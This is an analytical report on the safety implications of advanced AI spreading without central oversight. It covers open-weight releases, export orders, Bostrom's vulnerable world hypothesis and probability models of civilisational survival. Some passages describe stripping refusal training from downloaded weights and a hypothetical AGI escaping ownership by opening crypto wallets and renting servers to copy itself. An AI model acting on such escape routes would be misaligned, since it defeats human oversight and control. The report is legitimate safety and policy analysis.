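# Advanced AI Widely Distributed Without Central Oversight: Scenarios and What They Imply for Safety

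## What it means for advanced AI to be widely distributed without oversight

Advanced artificial intelligence is widely distributed without oversight when many people, firms and states run or build it for themselves, and nobody can watch, stop or undo what they do with it. Part of this arrangement already exists, but most people who use advanced AI still use it as a service. They type requests into a website or an app, which sends them to computers controlled by a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The company can read a request, block it, close the customer's account, or switch the whole system off.

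Advanced AI is widely distributed, as the term is used here, when many independent actors can run, modify or train it themselves. Central oversight means that some authority, such as a company, a government or an international body, can monitor how people use AI, refuse particular uses, or withdraw a system after release. The problems people worry about arise when AI is widely distributed without this oversight.

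### The basic terms

A current AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that developers set by training the model on enormous amounts of text, code and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that calling such models open source, as people often do, is usually wrong because the developers don't release the training data and code.

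The same paper describes seven levels of access to a model. At the first, outsiders have no access. At the second they can use the model through a chat application, and at the third through a programming interface. The fourth lets them fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. The fifth is the biggest step for oversight, because the company releases the weights themselves. The last two add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without.

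Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary in detail. OpenAI's charter, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider it conceivable that AI could drive humanity extinct even without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence.

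An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. An intent-aligned model helps a poisoner with the poisoning, so achieving intent alignment removes the danger of AI working against its operator but doesn't address the danger from operators who want to cause harm.

### Four degrees of distribution

In the mildest degree of distribution, many people use a few companies' services, and an authority keeps all three powers. Anthropic, for instance, runs automated systems that screen requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut accounts, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The monitoring is imperfect, and Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently make a model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

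A government can quickly, if bluntly, withdraw a model that sits on a company's servers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Amazon's cloud business said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fable 5 came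 back after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Four days after that order, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence (Park, 2026, *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*). No comparable order could take GLM-5.2 back. This is the next degree, in which many people run models they have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, says that after an open release the developer can no longer gate access, monitor use or roll the model back. Websites that host models can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone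 else has stored. There may be many copies by then. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over three million times a month from one hosting site alone.

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove nearly all of that behaviour with more training. For Llama 2, a model that Meta released openly, this cost about $200 in server fees, according to the AI Frontiers commentary. Flaws are also harder to fix after an open release. A company can fix a hosted model once for everybody, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it.

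Some control remains after a model is published. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models fit on a personal device, while others need specialised hardware. GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters. Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the largest open models is, for now, mainly a danger from well-resourced actors. A cloud company that rents out the hardware could in principle turn a customer away, and police can still arrest someone who commits a crime with a downloaded model. But the arrest comes after the harm, and the cloud company has leverage only while the hardware stays scarce, so the only firm point of control is before publication.

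Distribution would go further if many groups could train their own advanced models. Few can today because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If that changed, there would be no single developer to persuade, and each group would decide which safeguards to build in, if any. Monitoring would mean tracking chips, data centres and electricity. Refusal would mean refusing to sell them, and recall would mean finding every project and getting it to stop.

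Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" gives a reason to expect advanced AI to become more widely distributed. Suppose one group learns to direct one powerful AI system. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree about what to do with it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival research groups will want to replicate the system once they have seen what is possible. Each step increases either the number of people with a say or the number of systems in operation. I think few people would dispute that these incentives exist, but the argument doesn't include an estimate of how long the spread would take or how much a determined government could slow it.

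The most extreme case is an AI system that operates with no responsible owner. Critch and Krueger observe that owners can safely shut down most machines that exist today, but that the internet has no owner and is harder to shut down. The AI Frontiers commentary describes how an AGI might come to operate without an owner, by opening cryptocurrency wallets, sending payments and renting servers on which to run copies of itself. Nobody could then shut it down directly, but banks and server companies could cut off a customer they had identified as an AI, and investigators could look for traces in payments and network traffic.

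The commentary compares such systems to invasive species like the cane toad and the zebra mussel, which are very hard to remove once established. The comparison is fair as a warning about how difficult removal would be, but it gives much less support to the commentary's stronger claim that humanity's replacement is close to inevitable if AGI spreads. Invasive species thrive where they meet few defences, and a world full of AI would also contain AI working for the defenders. By contrast, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Z.ai has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence is indeed lacking.

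### Reach and oversight are separate

Distribution and oversight vary separately, so wider distribution does not necessarily mean less oversight, as the following examples show. "Reach" here means the number of people or organisations that can use a system.

| | Strong oversight | Weak or no oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Wide reach | ChatGPT, a hosted service with over a billion users | GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download |
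| Narrow reach | Mythos 5 in late June 2026, open only to organisations the US government had approved | The most capable models inside AI companies, on one critic's account |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). None of those users can run the model without OpenAI's consent, so this is wide use rather than wide distribution in the strict sense, which starts when people download a model's weights.

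The bottom right of the table is the contested part. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the AI systems inside the leading companies are far ahead of anything available for download, that the gravest danger is AI improving itself inside those companies, and that the companies will not regulate themselves. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. Some oversight does exist in this case, since a company can monitor and switch off its own systems, and the June order showed that a government can intervene in a company when it chooses. But danielms sees no outside rule that would make the companies stop. Keeping AI in a few companies therefore does not by itself ensure that anyone oversees them.

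There are also good reasons to distribute AI widely. Tse and colleagues say it lets outsiders scrutinize models, researchers do safety work that needs direct access to the weights, organizations use AI where data cannot leave the premises, and defenders run security tools on their own machines. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

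### One pole or many

That last argument belongs to an older debate about who would hold power in a world with very capable AI. In a unipolar world, a single AI-equipped power dominates. In a multipolar world, there are several or many such powers, and none can dominate the rest. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, describes a wide range between the two. At one extreme, a single superintelligent system under one global authority keeps order through surveillance and enforcement. At the other, a varied network of people, AI agents and mixtures of the two cooperates through shared rules and institutions. Worlds where a few governments each run a national AI project, or where many firms and non-profits collaborate, fall in between.

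The essay lists dangers at each end. With many poles, they are the spread of biological and cyber weapons, repeated takeover attempts, and traps in which everyone acts in their own interest and ends up worse off. With one pole, they are the permanent imposition of one group's values, stagnation, corruption, a single point of failure, and the risk that rivals strike first to prevent the takeover. The essay doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, and concludes only that people have explored the multipolar end too little.

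The number of major powers with advanced AI doesn't determine how widely AI is distributed. Two superpowers with locked-down national projects would make a multipolar world with hardly any distribution. Power could also be close to unipolar despite wide distribution, if everyone had last year's open-weight model while one state held something far stronger. It therefore matters a great deal how far freely available models trail the frontier, meaning the most capable models.

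### Routes into such a world

Advanced AI could become widely distributed in at least four ways.

- Deliberate release: a developer publishes the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.
- Theft or leak: someone copies the weights out of a company without permission, and although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.
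- Falling cost of training: reproducing a given ability gets cheaper with time, so that more groups can afford to build it from scratch.
- Imitation, or distillation: a developer collects a large number of a stronger model's answers and trains another model to produce answers like them.

Only the first needs the original developer's consent. A ban on open release would leave the other three open.

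### Two questions, and the evidence for them

If advanced AI does become widely distributed and nobody can oversee it, two questions arise. The first is what would have to be true of AI's abilities, the strength of defences or people's behaviour for civilisation to last a given time. The second is how fast life would change, from jobs and prices to wars and governments. The answers depend on each other, because defences take time to build and faster change leaves less time to build them.

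People have studied these questions in several ways. Philosophers use thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, to work out which conditions would be fatal, but not how likely they are. Some researchers build probability models of such conditions, and the results are only as reliable as the inputs. Others model how quickly a capability spreads and whether defenders can keep up. People mostly use verbal arguments to debate whether many competing AIs would hold one another in check. Forecasters write year-by-year scenarios, which requires them to be specific but doesn't prove what will happen.

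Experiments provide more direct evidence. Researchers watch groups of AI agents interact or measure how much more a novice can do with AI help. Observing today's open-weight models is the closest thing to a real trial of wide distribution. Policy analysts study what governments could do to slow the spread or prepare for it, often by comparing AI with earlier technologies.

None of these methods lets anyone observe the full scenario. The models that people can download today are less capable than frontier models and fall short of AGI, and no experiment can include several billion people, their governments and their conflicts. History will happen only once, so nobody can compare many outcomes to see how often humanity survives, and the worst outcome would leave no one to record it. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may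 entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to the harm.

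## Thought experiments on surviving a technology nobody controls

One way to think about whether civilisation could survive a technology that nobody controls is to imagine a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) retells the history of the nuclear bomb with one fact changed. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's version, it requires a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery,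 arranged in a particular way.

Szilard would want to keep his discovery secret, but his colleagues wouldn't stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Physics would also keep advancing, and before long any inventive science student could make the same discovery.

Suppose Szilard and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban without giving away the secret. It has to close university physics departments, and the physicists who lose their jobs try to guess what the danger is. Some guess correctly, and a few of those tell their friends or publish in protest. Even if every American kept quiet, scientists in other countries would make the same discovery.

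The remaining option is confiscation, which governments might find the will to try after explosions over a few cities. They could ban glass and seize batteries, though no civilisation can give up metal. Broken glass would remain for years and some people would hide their batteries, so nihilists, extortionists and the curious would go on destroying cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass under constant surveillance, and anyone caught with forbidden materials may be executed on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb, and the knowledge remains a danger to whoever rebuilds.

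Secrecy fails in this story because ideas spread and people rediscover them, and confiscation fails because the ingredients are everywhere. Downloadable AI models are more like the idea than the ingredients, because copies can't be recalled once they spread, though the hardware for the largest models is much easier to find and count than glass. Unlike a bomb, a model can at most help someone make or use a weapon, and we can't tell from the story how much it would help.

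### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its precise form, it holds that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

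1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see their vital security at stake.
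3. Diverse motivations. The world has a large number of actors with the usual human range of motives. Many of them pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. The threshold is far short of extinction, so a devastated civilisation could later recover.

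Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, a vulnerable world can save itself by leaving the semi-anarchic condition, which he envisions happening through far stronger policing and global governance. A world without central oversight of AI would not necessarily have all three features of that condition. For example, a government that did not know what people were asking their AI models could still monitor the laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

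### Which vulnerabilities AI could create

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types according to who causes the damage and why.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the devastation happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | By accident, through a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people would have accepted |
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction, and the apocalyptic residual uses them |
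| 2a | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power can destroy its rival's arsenal and escape retaliation | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": the planet warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | A great many actors each gain from doing something slightly harmful |

Type 1 is the closest fit to AI that anyone can run. The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably escape, and civilisation might well cope. If the same team could spend that year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. When attacks are very easy, many fairly small ones could also bring it down. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one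 person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. That is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and they would not need to coordinate.

AI could create a Type 1 vulnerability by making other weapons easier to build or use. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it confers and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, rather than a "rogue" system that escapes control. Some participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, raised similar worries about nearer dangers in individual comments, which are not findings of the survey. One said that AI is already lowering the barrier to highly effective cyberattacks, and another said that open models are spreading faster than governance can keep up.

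The AI version of the safe first strike involves fewer actors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that the leading superpower in an AI race will at some point be able to neutralise its adversaries cheaply and quickly. If rivals believe this, each has a reason to rush or to strike early. Bostrom mentions a race to superintelligence as a possible real case of Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Wide distribution of AI would do little to remove this incentive as long as only the most advanced systems gave a decisive advantage.

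For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the world. Something similar could happen with AI if every firm that replaced a human check with an unsupervised agent saved a little money and added a little risk. It is much less clear that these risks would add up to devastation, because many AI failures would stay local, unlike greenhouse gases, which all collect in one atmosphere.

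Accidents are harder to classify. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Nielsen (2026) opens *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of superintelligence, with this case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, so that a malfunction or a misaligned goal would be enough to set off the disaster. Such an accident fits Bostrom's Type 0 only if people would have taken the risk even with adequate coordination. If developers know about the danger and carry on because their rivals will, the case belongs under Type 2a.

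Wide distribution makes accidents harder to prevent. One careful developer achieves little if careless ones follow with the same technology. Bostrom also points out that when actors can each take a step independently, the probability that somebody takes it approaches one as the number of actors grows.

### The survival inference

The easy-nukes story runs forward from a technology to a catastrophe. One can also run it backward, by supposing that civilisation has survived for a long time and asking what must have been true. The forward argument goes like this:

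1. Many independent actors hold cheap means of devastating civilisation.
2. Nobody can reliably stop them from using those means.
3. Over a long enough period, some of them would try.
4. Enough of these attempts would succeed, because defences would not keep the damage below the level of devastation.
5. Therefore civilisation would very probably be devastated within that period.

Now suppose that the period has passed, that there is still no central oversight (so premise 2 holds), and that civilisation has not been devastated. At least one of the following must then be true:

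- Weaker means: what people could cheaply get hold of was never that destructive, so premise 1 was false.
- Working defences: people made attacks but the damage stayed tolerable, so premise 4 was false.
- Different motives: hardly anyone who could attack wanted to, so premise 3 was false.
- Luck: the premises were true, and the improbable happened.

Philosophers have applied the same reasoning to AI that is itself dangerous. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine "survival stories", accounts of how humanity might survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. In one, AI systems become that powerful, but people align them with human values, so they don't destroy humanity. The three then challenge the story's plausibility. The four ways out of the survival inference need the same scrutiny.

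Defences are attractive because they require no control over anybody. Vaccines and protective equipment could limit an engineered epidemic without any surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that Bostrom calls for surveillance of everyone in the case of a germ so powerful that a single malicious release could kill billions, which is a narrower claim than his critics often suppose. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* is less hopeful about defence in general, because societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers rather than by giving everyone body armour, which would not be feasible. The commenter recommends going case by case. That seems right, because a defence against germs does not protect the power grid, and civilisation survives only if each dangerous capability meets one of the four conditions.

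Bostrom estimates that changing motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing attackers a new technology would require. It could be one or many thousands, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten (the logarithm of 2). If the possibilities span three to six powers of ten, that gets the world out of danger in only 5 to 10 per cent of them.

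Surviving by luck becomes less likely over time, because each year is another chance for something to go wrong. How quickly the odds fall depends on numbers that the verbal argument doesn't give. The period of danger might also be short. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and one closes when protection becomes affordable, so civilisation may need luck only until then.

The inference puts a limit on easily obtained destructive capability, not on intelligence in general. Nuclear weapons show the difference. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed a crude bomb able to bring down a skyscraper needed only plutonium, high explosives and a few things from a hardware store. Energy isn't the obstacle either, since Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to one kilotonne of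 explosive would cost about $50,000. Individuals can't build such bombs because they can't get the plutonium. Everyone could have a brilliant adviser on bomb design and still be unable to build one. A civilisation could therefore survive with superintelligence in every home, provided that the most destructive things stayed expensive, slow or easy to block. The worry is that a good enough adviser would also find a way around the missing ingredient.

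The inference is also not a prediction. If a skydiver is alive after a jump, the parachute almost certainly opened, but nobody can use this reasoning before the jump to predict whether it will open. Likewise, "if civilisation survives, its defences worked" can be true even if the defences are very unlikely to work. The premises aren't predictions either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that catastrophe scenarios "should not be confused with established forecasts", since many depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated or on conditions that may never arise.

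### Whether past survival is evidence

Humanity's survival of many past inventions is weaker evidence than it seems that the next one will be survivable, because if any had caused extinction, nobody would be left to know it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate how often such catastrophes happen.

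The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, tests this with a model of supervolcanoes. Suppose that before each generation there is a 50 per cent chance of an eruption, and that life survives an eruption only 10 per cent of the time. A generation can then follow either a quiet period (probability 0.5) or an eruption that life survives (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). In the histories that anyone is alive to study, eruptions therefore occur at a rate of 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven. The true rate is 5.5 times as high, and this gap is the shadow that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

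Thomas accepts the arithmetic but points out that it ignores the evidence that life has survived this long. Life has about one chance in 400 of lasting ten generations if the true eruption rate is 50 per cent, but about a 43 per cent chance if the rate is one in eleven. Long survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so someone with a long record should believe roughly the rate they see in it.

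Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction, to show that it doesn't matter that the dead can't examine the past. Unlike an Earthling, Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But if she and an Earthling have the same records, they have the same evidence about volcanoes, so they should reach the same conclusion.

*A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow against three counterarguments, one of which relies on the "self-indication assumption", a principle about what people may infer from the fact that they exist. Thomas's argument against the shadow doesn't need that principle. It needs only the rule that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, though he concedes that using the rule here is controversial. His argument seems the better one, but it doesn't make the past very reassuring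 about AI. In the model, the risk stays the same from one generation to the next, as it may with volcanoes. Past generations never lived with cheap and widely held means of devastation, so their survival is evidence about a different situation.

The nearest thing to a precedent is the nuclear age, which is short and involves few actors. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. Scholars still disagree about how much luck it took to avoid nuclear war. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding it, and also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability of war was always very low.

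Nielsen argues that an easy route to ruin could exist even if it has not yet been found by accident. People have dismissed "ice-nine", a fictional form of water that freezes all the water it touches, on the grounds that it would already have formed by chance. In Nielsen's view, this reasoning holds only for random search. Water molecules can arrange themselves in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried almost none of them, but someone who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous ones. New weapons usually come from this kind of directed search. Advanced AI would make such searches easier, so the absence of accidental discoveries is weak evidence of what people with AI could find deliberately.

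### Objections from Hanson, Nielsen and Ćirković

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is getting more vulnerable. He had yet to see any data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, as many people in technology claim. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's colleagues, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg reckons that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons require large support teams.

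This is good evidence against a steady rise, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on one, because a black ball could arrive without any trend before it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nothing burns there, and a chart of fire damage would show zero until someone learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and the sands catch fire across the planet. (Nielsen hasn't checked the chemistry in detail.) Cost figures can mislead as well. A reader of Hanson's post observed that thieves don't pay what it cost to build a weapon. Similarly, people who download an AI model don't pay for its training. Hanson's objection still bears on probability, because without a trend there is less reason to think that a black ball is close.

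Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". It is easy to invent extreme scenarios that call for more government or for less, and very hard to weigh the two kinds against each other. Bostrom admits that his paper contains almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and world government. He replies that he offers one consideration among several, with a weight roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't resolve Hanson's objection to using such scenarios to set policy. The objection doesn't apply to the survival inference, which makes no recommendations.

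Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously and objects mainly to its form and to Bostrom's remedy. He compares it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis" that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He sees a continuum between the two. He notes that neither can be tested in the usual way, because both are about all possible future technologies. Whether a "recipe for ruin" exists depends on more than the laws of physics. A germ can cause a pandemic only if existing immune systems can't handle it, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant walls.

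The idea is still usable even if all of this is right. Nielsen thinks that knowledge of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. People can also test whether a particular AI model helps novices with a particular weapon, even though nobody can test a claim about every future technology. Nielsen's point about fire engines is more useful here, because it means that a society can sometimes turn a black ball grey by changing the conditions around the technology. He is extremely hesitant about Bostrom's surveillance remedy, suspects that there are other solutions, and wonders whether people could design surveillance with strong guarantees for liberty.

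In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look like pure chance. He argues that technologies build on one another, so researchers could map which ones lead to which, as in the "technology trees" of strategy games. They could then locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. To those who think the space of technologies is too complex to map, he answers that people have often wrongly declared things impossible, as Auguste Comte did with learning the chemical composition of the stars.

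Bostrom already goes some way towards this when he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which requires some idea of which are which. But a good map of black balls would also help anyone who wanted to find one, a problem that Ćirković's answer about complexity doesn't address. The map's makers would face Szilard's choice between explaining the danger and hiding it. They might share only the parts that help defenders, but without central oversight, nobody could make everyone else avoid the technologies marked as dangerous.

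Ćirković also suggests that Bostrom's remedy could make matters worse. If totalitarian rule drives people into the apocalyptic residual, heavier surveillance could create more of the attackers it is meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, but his main illustration is the novel, and he says the effect needs more research. Judging by Bostrom's own figures, the effect would also be modest. If halving the number of willing attackers removes only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, doubling the number should add only about as much.

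## Probability models of survival with many capable actors

Quantifying the survival inference requires knowing how many actors could end civilisation and how likely each is to do so in a given year. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, builds a model from these two quantities alone. Sotos is mainly concerned with engineered plagues, but the same arithmetic applies to any weapon.

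### The two-parameter model

Let E be the number of capable actors and P the yearly chance that each of them ends civilisation. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives all of them for y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

The median lifetime is the number of years after which the chance of survival has fallen to one half. For small P it is about 0.7/(EP) years, where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. EP is roughly the yearly risk to civilisation as a whole, so having ten times as many actors raises that risk about as much as making each actor ten times as dangerous.

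Sotos starts with 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to bring down civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. Civilisation's median lifetime is then 231 years. With 30,000 such people, it is 23 years. He counts civilisation as ended if humans go extinct or if it collapses so deeply that people could no longer, for example, send signals to other stars.

To get a more realistic E, he used PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. Between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 people wrote five or more papers that had "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median lifetime would be less than four years. He also estimated E from wealth, using the same formula. If a plague cost $1 billion to make, 2,755 people and families could have afforded one, and the median would be 251 years. If it cost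 $50 billion, only about two dozen could have, and the median would be about 29,000 years.

These results differ so much because nobody has measured E or P. Writing five papers on genetics doesn't show that someone could make a germ that ends civilisation, and if no such germ is possible, E is zero. P is an assumption, though Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low.

If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation every year since the end of 2015, it would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Its survival is therefore some evidence against those two numbers together, if Thomas is right that survivors can learn from having survived. But survival hardly helps to tell smaller risks apart, because the chance of eleven years without a catastrophe is 90 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and 99 per cent if it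 is 0.1 per cent.

### The survival constraint

The formula also works in reverse. Choose a period of T years and a chance s of surviving it, and the yearly risk must satisfy

EP ≤ −ln(s)/T

For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years, EP can be at most about 0.00105, or one in 950 a year, so each actor must be less dangerous as the number of actors grows.

| Capable actors (E) | Highest tolerable yearly chance for each (P) |
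|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 950,000 |
| 180,000 | 1 in 170 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 950 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 950 billion |

For comparison, the United States has five to eight homicides a year per 100,000 people. If a million people could end civilisation, each would have to be tens of thousands of times less likely to do so than an average American is to kill somebody. Raising the target to a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century, or a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, lowers the limit on EP about tenfold.

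Nobody could wait long enough to confirm that a civilisation meets the constraint. Showing with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.00105 would take more than 2,800 years without a catastrophe. Researchers therefore have to estimate the risk from its parts.

### Adding a defence

We can split the risk into the chance that an actor tries and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Let a be the yearly chance that a capable actor makes an attempt, and d the share of attempts that defences stop. The yearly risk is then E × a × (1 − d). The next table uses Sotos's 180,000 people and sets a at one in a million.

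| Share of attempts stopped | Median lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 years | 1 in 66 million |
| 90% | 39 years | 17% |
| 99% | 385 years | 84% |
| 99.9% | 3,850 years | 98% |

Defences that stop 90 per cent of attacks still leave civilisation with poor odds of surviving a century. For a 90 per cent chance of survival, they would have to stop about 99.4 per cent. If the number of attackers then grew tenfold, the share of attacks that get through would have to fall tenfold to keep the risk the same.

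The table treats attempts and defences as separate, but weak defences can also encourage people to try. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, include this effect in a model of states that secretly build nuclear weapons. They assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, or about 0.05 attempts a year in total. That is close to the historical rate of 0.06, which they calculate by counting programmes that began after 1991 and later came to light. In the model, the chance of detection depends on the gap between the technology for hiding a programme and the technology for finding one, and never falls below 10 per cent.

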